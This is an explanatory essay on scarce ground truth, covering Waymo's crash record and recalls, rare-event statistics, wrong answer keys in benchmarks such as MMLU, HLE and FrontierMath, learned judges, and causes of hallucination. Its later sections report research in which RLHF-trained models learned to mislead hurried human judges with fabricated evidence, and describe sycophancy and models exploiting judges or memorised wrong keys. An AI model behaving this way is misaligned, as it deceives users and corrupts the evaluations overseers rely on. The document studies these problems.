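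One could test a simulator directly by scoring several driving policies in it, driving each of them on real roads and comparing the rankings. Each policy would need to drive enough miles to produce some failures, which makes the test expensive for rare failures. Waymo's public crash figures can't replace this test because they combine many software releases and don't include simulated scores, but they do show how a system developed partly with simulation performs on real roads.

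### Waymo's crash record

Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated were also 82% less frequent, and crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% less frequent. That is about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 at the human rate.

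Waymo takes its crash counts from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The human rates come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag comparison doesn't use the correction, so the overall result doesn't depend on it.

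Waymo has published its method in peer-reviewed papers, but it is still assessing itself. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did a separate analysis for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Rise of the machines*. Many of the crashes that operators report are too minor for a human driver to report to the police, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have done so. They counted 64 reportable crashes, including doubtful cases, in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

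Both analyses find a lower rate of injury crashes for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, but their estimates of the human rate differ widely. Waymo puts it at 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of only about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from location. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use, while Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area, and crash rates are generally higher in dense areas. The analyses also cover different periods. The estimated reduction in injury crashes in the city is 90% in Waymo's analysis and 76% using Teoh and colleagues' figures.

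Their study also bears on whether people can predict what driverless cars will do. Other cars rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. If Waymo's cars often braked unexpectedly, they should have been hit more often. But the estimate is based on only 13 crashes, and its confidence interval just includes no difference.

Part of the reduction in injuries is due to empty cars rather than driving skill. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes had nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the effect using driverless crashes from several operators. Someone was injured in 28% of these crashes, compared with 66% of the human drivers' crashes. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people in them, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. But Waymo points out that its airbags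 inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that inflate airbags have fallen just as much as crashes that injure people.

Teoh and colleagues also caution that having a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't make a system safe, since the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Their analysis is only partly independent because Waymo supplied the mileage and the crash descriptions.

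### School buses and a flooded road

Crash rates omit dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. The Austin school district said that in one case a student was still crossing the road. These incidents caused no collisions, so the crash comparison doesn't include them.

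Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and gave its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how it predicted other road users' actions. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off. Both rules are sensible individually, but the software wrongly put keeping out of the way ahead of staying stopped for the school bus.

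Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who claimed that the update had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers". But CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that by early December the Austin school district had recorded another violation, which happened after the fix.

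On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin drove past a school bus while its stop arms were still out. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car had first stopped correctly and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car proceeded. A simulation of the driving policy alone would not have revealed this failure, because the wrong information came from a person. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which suggests that "better than human drivers" may not be a demanding standard here.

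In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Waymo writes in the recall report that it validated the fix before installing it, but doesn't explain how, so it's unclear whether simulation, road testing or some other check missed the remaining problem. The episode shows that a software change can introduce a new kind of failure in a system that has already driven about 100 million miles, and that the first repair may not be enough.

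A second recall, in spring 2026, covered 3,791 vehicles. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* describes an empty car that encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. On faster roads, the software might slow a car for standing water but not stop it. The same day, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps. Such restrictions keep cars away from floods, so they can reduce the risk before the cars get better at handling them.

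### Why rare harms take so long to measure

Red lights come up on every trip, but fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet can drive for years without providing much evidence about them. Suppose a fleet has λ fatal crashes per mile on average and they happen independently. The probability of none in n miles is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. If a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on its rate is therefore about

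3/n

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, so the *rule of three* gives an upper bound of 3 per 50 million miles, or 6 per 100 million. Human drivers in the same places and years were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo's record is thus compatible with a rate almost three times the human one. A fleet with the human rate would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and would have a 33% chance of having none.

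Bringing the upper bound down to 2.2 per 100 million miles takes about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Showing that a fleet has a tenth of the human rate would take 1.36 billion miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a lower national figure of 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, which would raise the 136 million miles to between 214 and 273 million. This figure counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes, and it includes freeways.

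Waymo has now driven more than 136 million miles, but it doesn't list fatal crashes separately, and it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. Its 3 or so crashes with a serious injury or death include any fatal ones. The 95% upper bound for 271.3 million miles depends heavily on how many of them were fatal:

| Fatal crashes | Upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
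| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

Against the human rate of 2.2, the difference between one fatal crash and two would decide whether the data showed an improvement.

The calculation also assumes a constant rate, but the software keeps changing. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that pace, Waymo's cars would have driven about 22 million miles in the eleven weeks between the August release that caused the school-bus problem and the start of the repair. Even with no fatal crashes, that distance would only show that the release's fatal-crash rate was below 14 per 100 million miles, an upper limit more than six times the human figure.

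A simulator can cover the distance much faster. Gigaflow's vehicles drive 136 million miles in about a day and a half, but driving them without a crash would only put an upper limit on the crash rate in Gigaflow. Waymo has used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replace one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This provides evidence about fatal crashes without waiting for new ones, but human drivers got into all the reconstructed crashes, so they can't reveal new kinds of mistake that only the software would make.

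## Why is ground truth scarce in question answering?

When a system gives a wrong answer, usually nothing records the mistake, whereas a simulator or a damaged wheel shows that a car has hit a kerb. The person who asked may believe the answer and never find out. To discover the mistake, someone has to establish the right answer separately, and how hard that is depends on the question.

### What would settle a question?

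| What would settle it | Example | Usual source of training answers | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking it up | What is the speed limit on this road? | Web text, reference works, exams | Cheap, but mistakes get copied too |
| Expert judgement | Who had right of way in this collision? | Exams, paid specialists | Minutes to days of a specialist's time |
| Weighing evidence | Do driverless taxis injure fewer people than human drivers do? | Research reviews, specialists | Slow, and new evidence can change the answer |
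| Nothing agreed | How much risk may a car impose on pedestrians to save its passengers time? | Annotators' preferences, or a policy that the developer writes | Records an opinion rather than a fact |

Even looking up an answer may not settle whether it is correct, because sources can disagree. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects that developers long used to compare language models. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) checked a sample of its answers against outside sources. One question asks how corrupt people in Ethiopia thought their political parties were in 2013. Our World in Data seemed to confirm the recorded answer, but Transparency International's Global Corruption Barometer conflicted with it.

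Questions that require weighing evidence are hard to grade against an answer key. For example, Waymo and the insurers' institute studied the company's crash record over different periods and found different reductions in injury crashes, so a grader whose key has one figure would reject a careful answer based on the other.

Web text is the cheapest source of answers because a model absorbs them while learning to predict the next word, with no payment per question, but nobody has checked most of them. Exams are better because a teacher or an examining board has already decided the answers, but the supply is limited and copying them introduces new mistakes. For example, students collected MMLU's questions from free online sources. In some college chemistry questions that ran over several lines, the end of the question became option A and the real option D disappeared.

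Experts can write new questions, but this is expensive. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and graduate degree holders. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, or $200 per published question. At that rate, a set the size of Big-Math (215,608 problems) would cost about $43 million. Paying for all the work would cost more, since contributors also worked for a place on the author list and most of their attempts were not accepted. The organisers also banned open-ended questions and subjective interpretation, so the set contains few answers of the last two kinds in the table.

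### How annotators check one another

The simplest form of quality control is double annotation, in which two people answer the same question without seeing each other's answers. The driverless-car company Wayve collected two answers to each of 500 questions about short driving videos from a group of more than 20 people (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *LingoQA*). When the two answers conflicted, the team collected two more and kept the meaning that most people had given.

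The percentage of cases in which two annotators agree can be misleading, because they will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if each annotator gave the same mix of verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two annotators examine 100 exam questions and mark each as faulty or sound:

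| | Second annotator: faulty | Second annotator: sound |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: faulty | 48 | 9 |
| First annotator: sound | 7 | 36 |

They agree on 48 + 36 = 84 questions, so p_o is 0.84. The first calls 57% of the questions faulty and the second 55%, so by chance they would agree on 0.57 × 0.55 + 0.43 × 0.45 = 0.507 of them. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507), or about 0.68.

Now suppose faults are rare. Each annotator marks 10 questions as faulty, but only two of these are the same. They still agree on 84 questions, the two they both mark as faulty and 82 they both call sound. Chance agreement is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa falls to 0.11. The annotators agree as often as before overall, but they agree on few of the faults.

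Gema and colleagues used kappa to measure how well annotators agreed on whether an MMLU question contained an error. Kappa was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. This is probably because an annotator can work out the answer to a logic question, whereas virology and human sexuality call for more interpretation. Even a high kappa doesn't show that the annotators are correct, since two who rely on the same outdated textbook can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

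When annotators disagree, the rule for settling the disagreement affects the result. HLE's organisers had students from leading US universities solve samples of 200 questions in full. The students, the organisers and the question writers then discussed each suspected error until they reached a consensus. The final estimate was that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions put the figure at about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed.

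The organisers defend the lower figure by noting that one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer, which the others had missed. That is a good reason to use several reviewers. But a reviewer could also drop a valid objection after discussing it with the question's author, so the higher figure isn't simply a mistake.

### How many answer keys are wrong?

Fourteen experts working with Gema and colleagues examined 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. These errors include unclear questions and questions with more than one right answer, so the share with the wrong answer marked as correct is lower. In virology, 57% of the questions they examined had errors, and about a third had the wrong answer marked as correct.

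After models scored above 90% on MMLU, developers moved to harder tests, which turned out to have more errors. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for reading scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in one such test, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the recorded answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

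Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains wrong answers partly because nobody had checked every solution. Its reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify the full reasoning behind each answer. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent a few minutes on each question.

The selection procedure made this worse. HLE accepted a question only if leading language models failed it, and a wrong key makes a model fail even when its answer is right. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 40 of them with wrong keys, and the models can correctly answer 85% of them. The models solve 816 of the 960 questions with correct keys, so the other 144 are accepted. Nearly all of the 40 with wrong keys are also accepted, because a model would have to make the same mistake as the contributor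 to match the key. Questions with wrong keys therefore rise from 4% of submissions to about 22% of the 184 accepted. The 4% is invented, but the acceptance rate is realistic, since contributors made over 70,000 attempts and the models failed about 13,000 questions.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the explanation accompanying the answer, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers.

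Among the questions that Zhai and colleagues didn't accept at first, they judged 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers to be wrong. They mostly couldn't decide in engineering and the humanities, partly because they attempted repairs only in subjects where they thought experts could settle the answer. Physics was one of those subjects, but most of its answers also ended up uncertain, perhaps because there were too few suitable reviewers rather than because of the subject itself.

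Some corrections are debatable. In speculative decoding, one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. One question is how often the second model accepts the draft if the two models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than always, because the chip performs the two calculations differently and the results vary a little. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, the theoretical answer. An engineer who had measured the rate might reasonably prefer the original.

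On the revised version, the models the team tested scored roughly 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average. On items where the team changed the question or the answer, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%. Some of these gains probably reflect bias towards the models, because the team used language models to find suspicious answers and suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but the new answer keys may still favour answers that models tend to give.

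One of the best-known tests in mathematics needed a major correction, even though mathematics should be the easiest subject to get right. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. A program scores each submitted answer, so there is little room for dispute about whether it matches the key. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then examined the problems, and Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

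Some of those errors may have been in the wording of the problems rather than in the answer key, so a perfect solver might have scored above 58% on the old version. But where the key was wrong, comparing answers with it flawlessly didn't help, and verifying the key meant solving the problem again, which takes a specialist days for the hardest problems.

AI has since made benchmark errors easier to correct. In 2024, Gema and colleagues found it hard to repair MMLU automatically, but two years later an AI-assisted review started the correction of FrontierMath. However, reviewers who check only the questions where a model disagrees with the answer key will miss every question that both get wrong in the same way.

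### What a wrong key does to a score

Suppose 6% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, about the share of faulty questions in MMLU. A system that always answers correctly will score 94%. To score 97%, a system must give the key's wrong answer on at least half of the questions where the key is wrong.

In general, if e is the share of wrong keys, a is a system's accuracy on the correctly keyed questions, and m is how often it matches the wrong keys, then

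score = a(1 − e) + me

If 6% of a test's answer keys are wrong, a system with an accuracy of 98% that never matches a wrong key would score 0.98 × 0.94 = 92.1%. A system with an accuracy of 95% that was trained on the test and memorised 60% of the wrong keys would score 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.6 × 0.06 = 92.9%. It would rank higher, although it is worse at answering questions.

In MMLU's professional law and formal logic subjects, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, which Gema and colleagues consider possible evidence of memorisation. Removing the faulty questions also changed the rankings. In virology, one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 moved from 16th place to joint first, and its score rose from 57% to 93%.

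Wrong answer keys cause a different problem in training, where they can penalize correct answers. Suppose a policy attempts a problem eight times, and six attempts reach the correct answer while one matches a wrong key. Only the attempt that matches the key earns a reward of 1, so the mean reward is 0.125. That attempt's advantage is 1 − 0.125 = +0.875, and each of the six correct attempts gets −0.125, so the update makes the correct answer less likely.

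### Why free text is hard to grade

A grader can check a short answer or a chosen option by comparing it with the key. But people usually want answers of a sentence or more, and even a correct key may not be enough to grade those. If the key is "The car should stop because a pedestrian is crossing", an exact-match checker will reject "Brake for the person on the zebra crossing", which means nearly the same thing.

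Counting shared words doesn't solve the problem. Only two of the eight words in that answer appear in the key, whereas "The car should go because no pedestrian is crossing" shares seven of its nine words with the key but means the opposite.

Marcu and colleagues found the same weakness in BLEU, a standard measure of overlap between sequences of words. People judged 57% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4V to be right, but its BLEU score was only 6.3. A model trained on the questions and answers without access to the videos scored 10.1, presumably because it had learned how the dataset's answers are phrased.

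A longer answer has to be split into separate claims and each one checked, because a single verdict on the whole answer would not show whether one claim was wrong or ten. A 300-word answer might make 20 factual claims. If each has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole answer has only a 0.97²⁰ ≈ 54% chance of being free of errors.

Checking claims one by one also gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. A checker that wrongly rejects 5% of true claims will reject at least one claim in 64% of perfectly accurate 20-claim answers. It also won't catch omissions, since every claim in an answer about a drug can be true even if the answer leaves out a dangerous side effect. Developers can list what a good answer must include, but someone has to write that list for each question.

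OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was an early attempt to make answers easier to check. It was a version of the language model GPT-3 that could search the web, save quotations and write an answer that cited them. Paid annotators compared pairs of answers and could use the quotations to judge whether the claims had support, without doing their own research. They preferred the best version's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time.

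Citations narrow the question from whether a claim is true to whether a quoted passage supports it. They don't show whether the passage is right, or whether the system ignored better sources that disagreed. The WebGPT paper notes that a more capable model might choose sources that annotators would find convincing rather than ones that give a fair picture.

General assistants with built-in web search have since replaced WebGPT, and specialised research systems search scientific papers. These tools are also useful for checking answer keys. FutureHouse used its own literature-search agent, Crow, alongside human experts to audit HLE. HLE's organisers also used models with web search to find questions whose answers were too easy to look up.

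### Asking questions about driving

Driving allows a fairly controlled comparison, because a company can use recordings of the same roads to train a car to drive or a model to answer questions. A simulator can score the driving, but a person has to judge whether a sentence describes the scene well.

LingoQA contains 419,900 question-and-answer pairs on 28,000 four-second clips. The questions cover what the car is doing, why, and what the driver should pay attention to. People couldn't have written so many answers at a reasonable cost, so drivers and annotators supplied short descriptions of what was happening, and language models expanded these into questions and answers. For one part of the dataset, annotators described every second of three half-hour drives in about 15 categories, and GPT-4 turned their notes into about 150,000 pairs. Only the test set of 500 questions and 1,000 answers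 came directly from people.

An older dataset, NuScenesQA, avoids most of the grading problem because its answers average one word. LingoQA's answers average 17 words, which leaves room for reasons but rules out exact matching. Marcu and colleagues therefore trained a judge model, Lingo-Judge, to estimate the probability that a model's answer is correct. Its inputs are the question, a human answer and the model's answer, but not the video. It compares the model's answer with each of the two human answers and keeps the higher estimate.

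Lingo-Judge agreed with human verdicts 95% of the time on a held-out test set. It could grade the full test in about ten seconds, while people took several days to rate the answers of 17 models. But its accuracy depended on the style of the answers:

| Model | Correct according to people | Correct according to Lingo-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wayve's model, trained on LingoQA | 57.1% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4V | 56.6% | 59.6% |
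| LLaVA, not trained on LingoQA | 39.0% | 49.4% |
| Fuyu, not trained on LingoQA | 17.7% | 45.4% |

Fuyu tended to write long answers, and Lingo-Judge sometimes gave these high scores even when they were wrong. The judge had learned from short answers in the style of the dataset, so its 95% accuracy didn't apply to Fuyu's long ones. A model rewarded by this judge during training could therefore raise its score by writing longer answers.

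The test also rewards guessing. The text-only model that did well on BLEU scored 38.8% on Lingo-Judge without seeing the video, nearly two-thirds of what Wayve's model scored. Many questions about driving have a likely answer whatever the video shows. If someone asks why the car is slowing down at a junction, "because the light is red" will often be right.

Multiple-choice questions remove the need for a learned judge, but someone has to write the wrong options. In *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*, Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026) at Zoox, another driverless-taxi company, tested what happens when a language model writes them. They took ten-second clips showing traffic from above and asked what a particular road user had done, such as turning or changing lanes. A program worked out the correct answer from the road user's movements, so ground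 truth was easy to obtain. Google's Gemini 2.5 then put the answer into words and wrote three wrong options.

A small model trained on these questions scored 93.8%. When the team blanked out the video, the model still scored 91.9% on questions that didn't offer "not visible" as an option, where guessing would give 25%. It had learned to recognise the correct option from the way Gemini worded it. The researchers had checked a sample of the questions for obvious giveaways, such as differences in length, and found none. Testing untrained models without the video revealed only part of the problem, since the best scored 38%.

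Kulgod and colleagues solved this by using the correct answers to other clips as the wrong options, instead of writing new ones, so that every option came from the same process. A newly trained model then scored 27.9% without the video, close to chance. Its score with the video also fell, from 93.8% to 75.7%, which suggests that the original questions had made the model look better at reading traffic than it was. The team brought the score with the video back up to 92.1% by also training the part of the model that processes images and leaving out the options for some questions early in training. The score without the video stayed near 30%.

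The experiment covers one small model and one type of question, so other datasets may leak less. But the original flaw came from turning the correct answers into language, not from a shortage of ground truth, because the program had already determined every answer.

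## What do models learn when their answers are poorly checked?

People ask language models many questions whose answers nobody has recorded, so developers often can't train the models directly on the truth. They instead use text that people wrote, people's opinions of the model's answers, and right-or-wrong grades on the questions that have an answer key. All of these can encourage a model to make plausible but false statements, which researchers call *hallucinations*.

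In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

### Errors from imitating text

A model that has only learned to imitate text would make such mistakes even if every sentence in its training text were true. Kalai and colleagues show this by comparing the task of producing true statements with that of recognising them.

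Suppose a test consists half of true statements from the same source as the training text and half of false ones picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. Count a statement as "true" if the model's probability for it is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. If V is the number of true ones, then

share of errors in the model's own output ≥ 2 × (share of the test it gets wrong) − V/E − δ

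The last term, δ, measures how poorly *calibrated* the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance. For the model, δ is the difference between how often it produces statements above the cutoff and how often such statements occur in the text it imitates.

The proof considers the two ways to fail the test. First, the model may put some false statements above the cutoff. Each of these has a probability of more than 1/E, so if they make up 10% of all false statements, the model produces them more than 10% of the time. Second, some of the true text may fall below the cutoff, say 30% of it. A perfectly calibrated model then also produces below-cutoff statements 30% of the time. True statements account for at most V/E of the model's total output here, because each has a probability of at most 1/E, and the rest of the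 30% must be errors. The model therefore produces errors at least 40% of the time, minus V/E. True and false statements each make up half of the test, so the model gets 20% of it wrong, and the factor of 2 is the ratio of 40% to 20%.

Training on text tends to keep δ small. If the model gave too little probability to the statements above the cutoff, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would fit the text better, and training would usually have made that change already.

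For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so V/E is tiny. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, the model cannot tell the right date from the others and can do little better than chance on the test. The bound then puts its error rate close to 100%, about what guessing among 365 dates would give.

Other errors have causes that are easier to fix. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, although there is only one. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and got it right. Reasoning cannot supply a birthday that was missing from the training text, however. Models also repeat mistakes in the text they imitate. The proof does not cover these errors because it assumes that the text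 is true.

### Facts that appear only once

A method found by Alan Turing can estimate how much a training set is missing, even though nobody can list the missing facts. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 randomly chosen statements about birthdays are about people who appear only once in the sample. The chance that the next statement will be about someone new is then roughly 200/1,000, or 20%. If the sample had covered nearly everyone, most people would have appeared several times.

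Kalai and colleagues use this *singleton rate* to predict errors. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, they expect a model trained only on that text to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and E is now the number of wrong answers per question. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the bound is about 18% for 100 million examples but 8% for one million. "At least 20%" is therefore an approximation for very large datasets. A companion result shows that a calibrated model can reduce its error rate to about the singleton rate, so the bound isn't far from the best possible.

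The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but it is imitating text in which writers seldom admit ignorance. An obituary gives a date of birth because its writer looked it up, while people who don't know the date mostly don't write about it. A calibrated model that imitates such text will express ignorance only as often as the writers did.

The 2025 paper limits its claim about hallucination to models that have only learned to imitate text. The title of an earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), can give the impression that no language model could avoid hallucinating. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which otherwise says "I don't know", would never hallucinate, but it would imitate human writing very poorly, so its δ would be large.

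Giving a model expert answers to copy can make hallucination worse. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on *abstention* (declining to answer), cites several studies in which fine-tuning a model on facts it hadn't seen before raised the risk of hallucination. Perhaps the model learns that it should answer questions of this kind but doesn't learn enough facts to answer them correctly.

### Turning approval into a reward

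Developers can instead have people judge the model's answers. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey of learning from human feedback that people usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. In one of their examples, a person asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The person preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that this might have changed.

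A *reward model* learns from many such comparisons. It is usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number, r, for each answer. Training adjusts these numbers so that the following formula predicts people's choices as well as possible:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, and if it is 2 higher, 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to every reward would not change the predictions. No particular reward therefore separates true answers from false ones. When both answers are wrong, one of them can still get a high reward.

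The policy then trains to maximise this reward minus τ times its KL divergence from its starting model. This penalty limits how much the policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes, and it resembles the one that kept a self-taught driving policy close to its human anchor.

Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose people can't check an answer, and 60% of them prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. The reward model will learn a difference of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 in favour of the wrong answer. If training maximises reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the original model, the optimal policy multiplies the original odds of the wrong answer over the right one by e^(0.41/τ). When τ is 0.1, this factor is about 58, so two answers that were equally likely at the start end up at 98% for the wrong one and 2% for the right one.

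Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite research showing that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Someone who has a few minutes to check an answer and no answer key has to rely partly on how it sounds.

### An experiment with hurried judges

Wen and colleagues tested whether this kind of training makes a model better at convincing people without making it more accurate. They chose tasks with known answers so they could compare people's judgments with the truth. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs.

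The team trained small models from 2023 and 2024 on rewards meant to resemble human judgement. For the questions, they tried one reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another based on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because the judges in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

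Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and weren't told which outputs came from the trained model.

| Task and training reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
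|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but afterward they defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. Models trained on actual correctness instead became more accurate and misled people far less often.

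In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the code. The software had cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model never received the passages. About a third of the programming problems were also incomplete.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on questions with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, using the general preferences as the reward. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. The short passages therefore explain much of the original result, though perhaps not all of it. They didn't repeat the part with human judges, and they didn't retrain on the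 programs or with the other reward model.

The original numbers are therefore a poor guide to what normal training does, but they may still be relevant to questions that are hard to check. The model couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could reward little except a convincing argument. Models and their judges are in a similar position on many real questions, although the judges usually know something about the subject.

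### Sycophancy

A model can also win approval by agreeing with people or flattering them, which researchers call *sycophancy*. If a driver says the other car caused a collision and asks who had right of way, an answer that blames the other car will probably please them. Wen and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. Sycophancy differs from the behaviour in their own experiment because the model only has to confirm a false belief the person already holds.

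The source of the feedback matters. Annotators compare answers to questions that usually don't concern them, while a product's users rate answers about their own arguments, health and work. Chandna and colleagues criticise the experiment but consider it clear that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. They say this has already happened in commercial systems, because of feedback from users rather than annotators.

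Sycophancy is easier to detect than most errors because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. A tester can describe the same collision twice, once as each driver, and ask who was at fault. If the model blames the other driver both times, at least one of its answers is wrong.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Grading against an answer key takes people's opinions out of the reward but usually gives no credit for admitting ignorance. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right.

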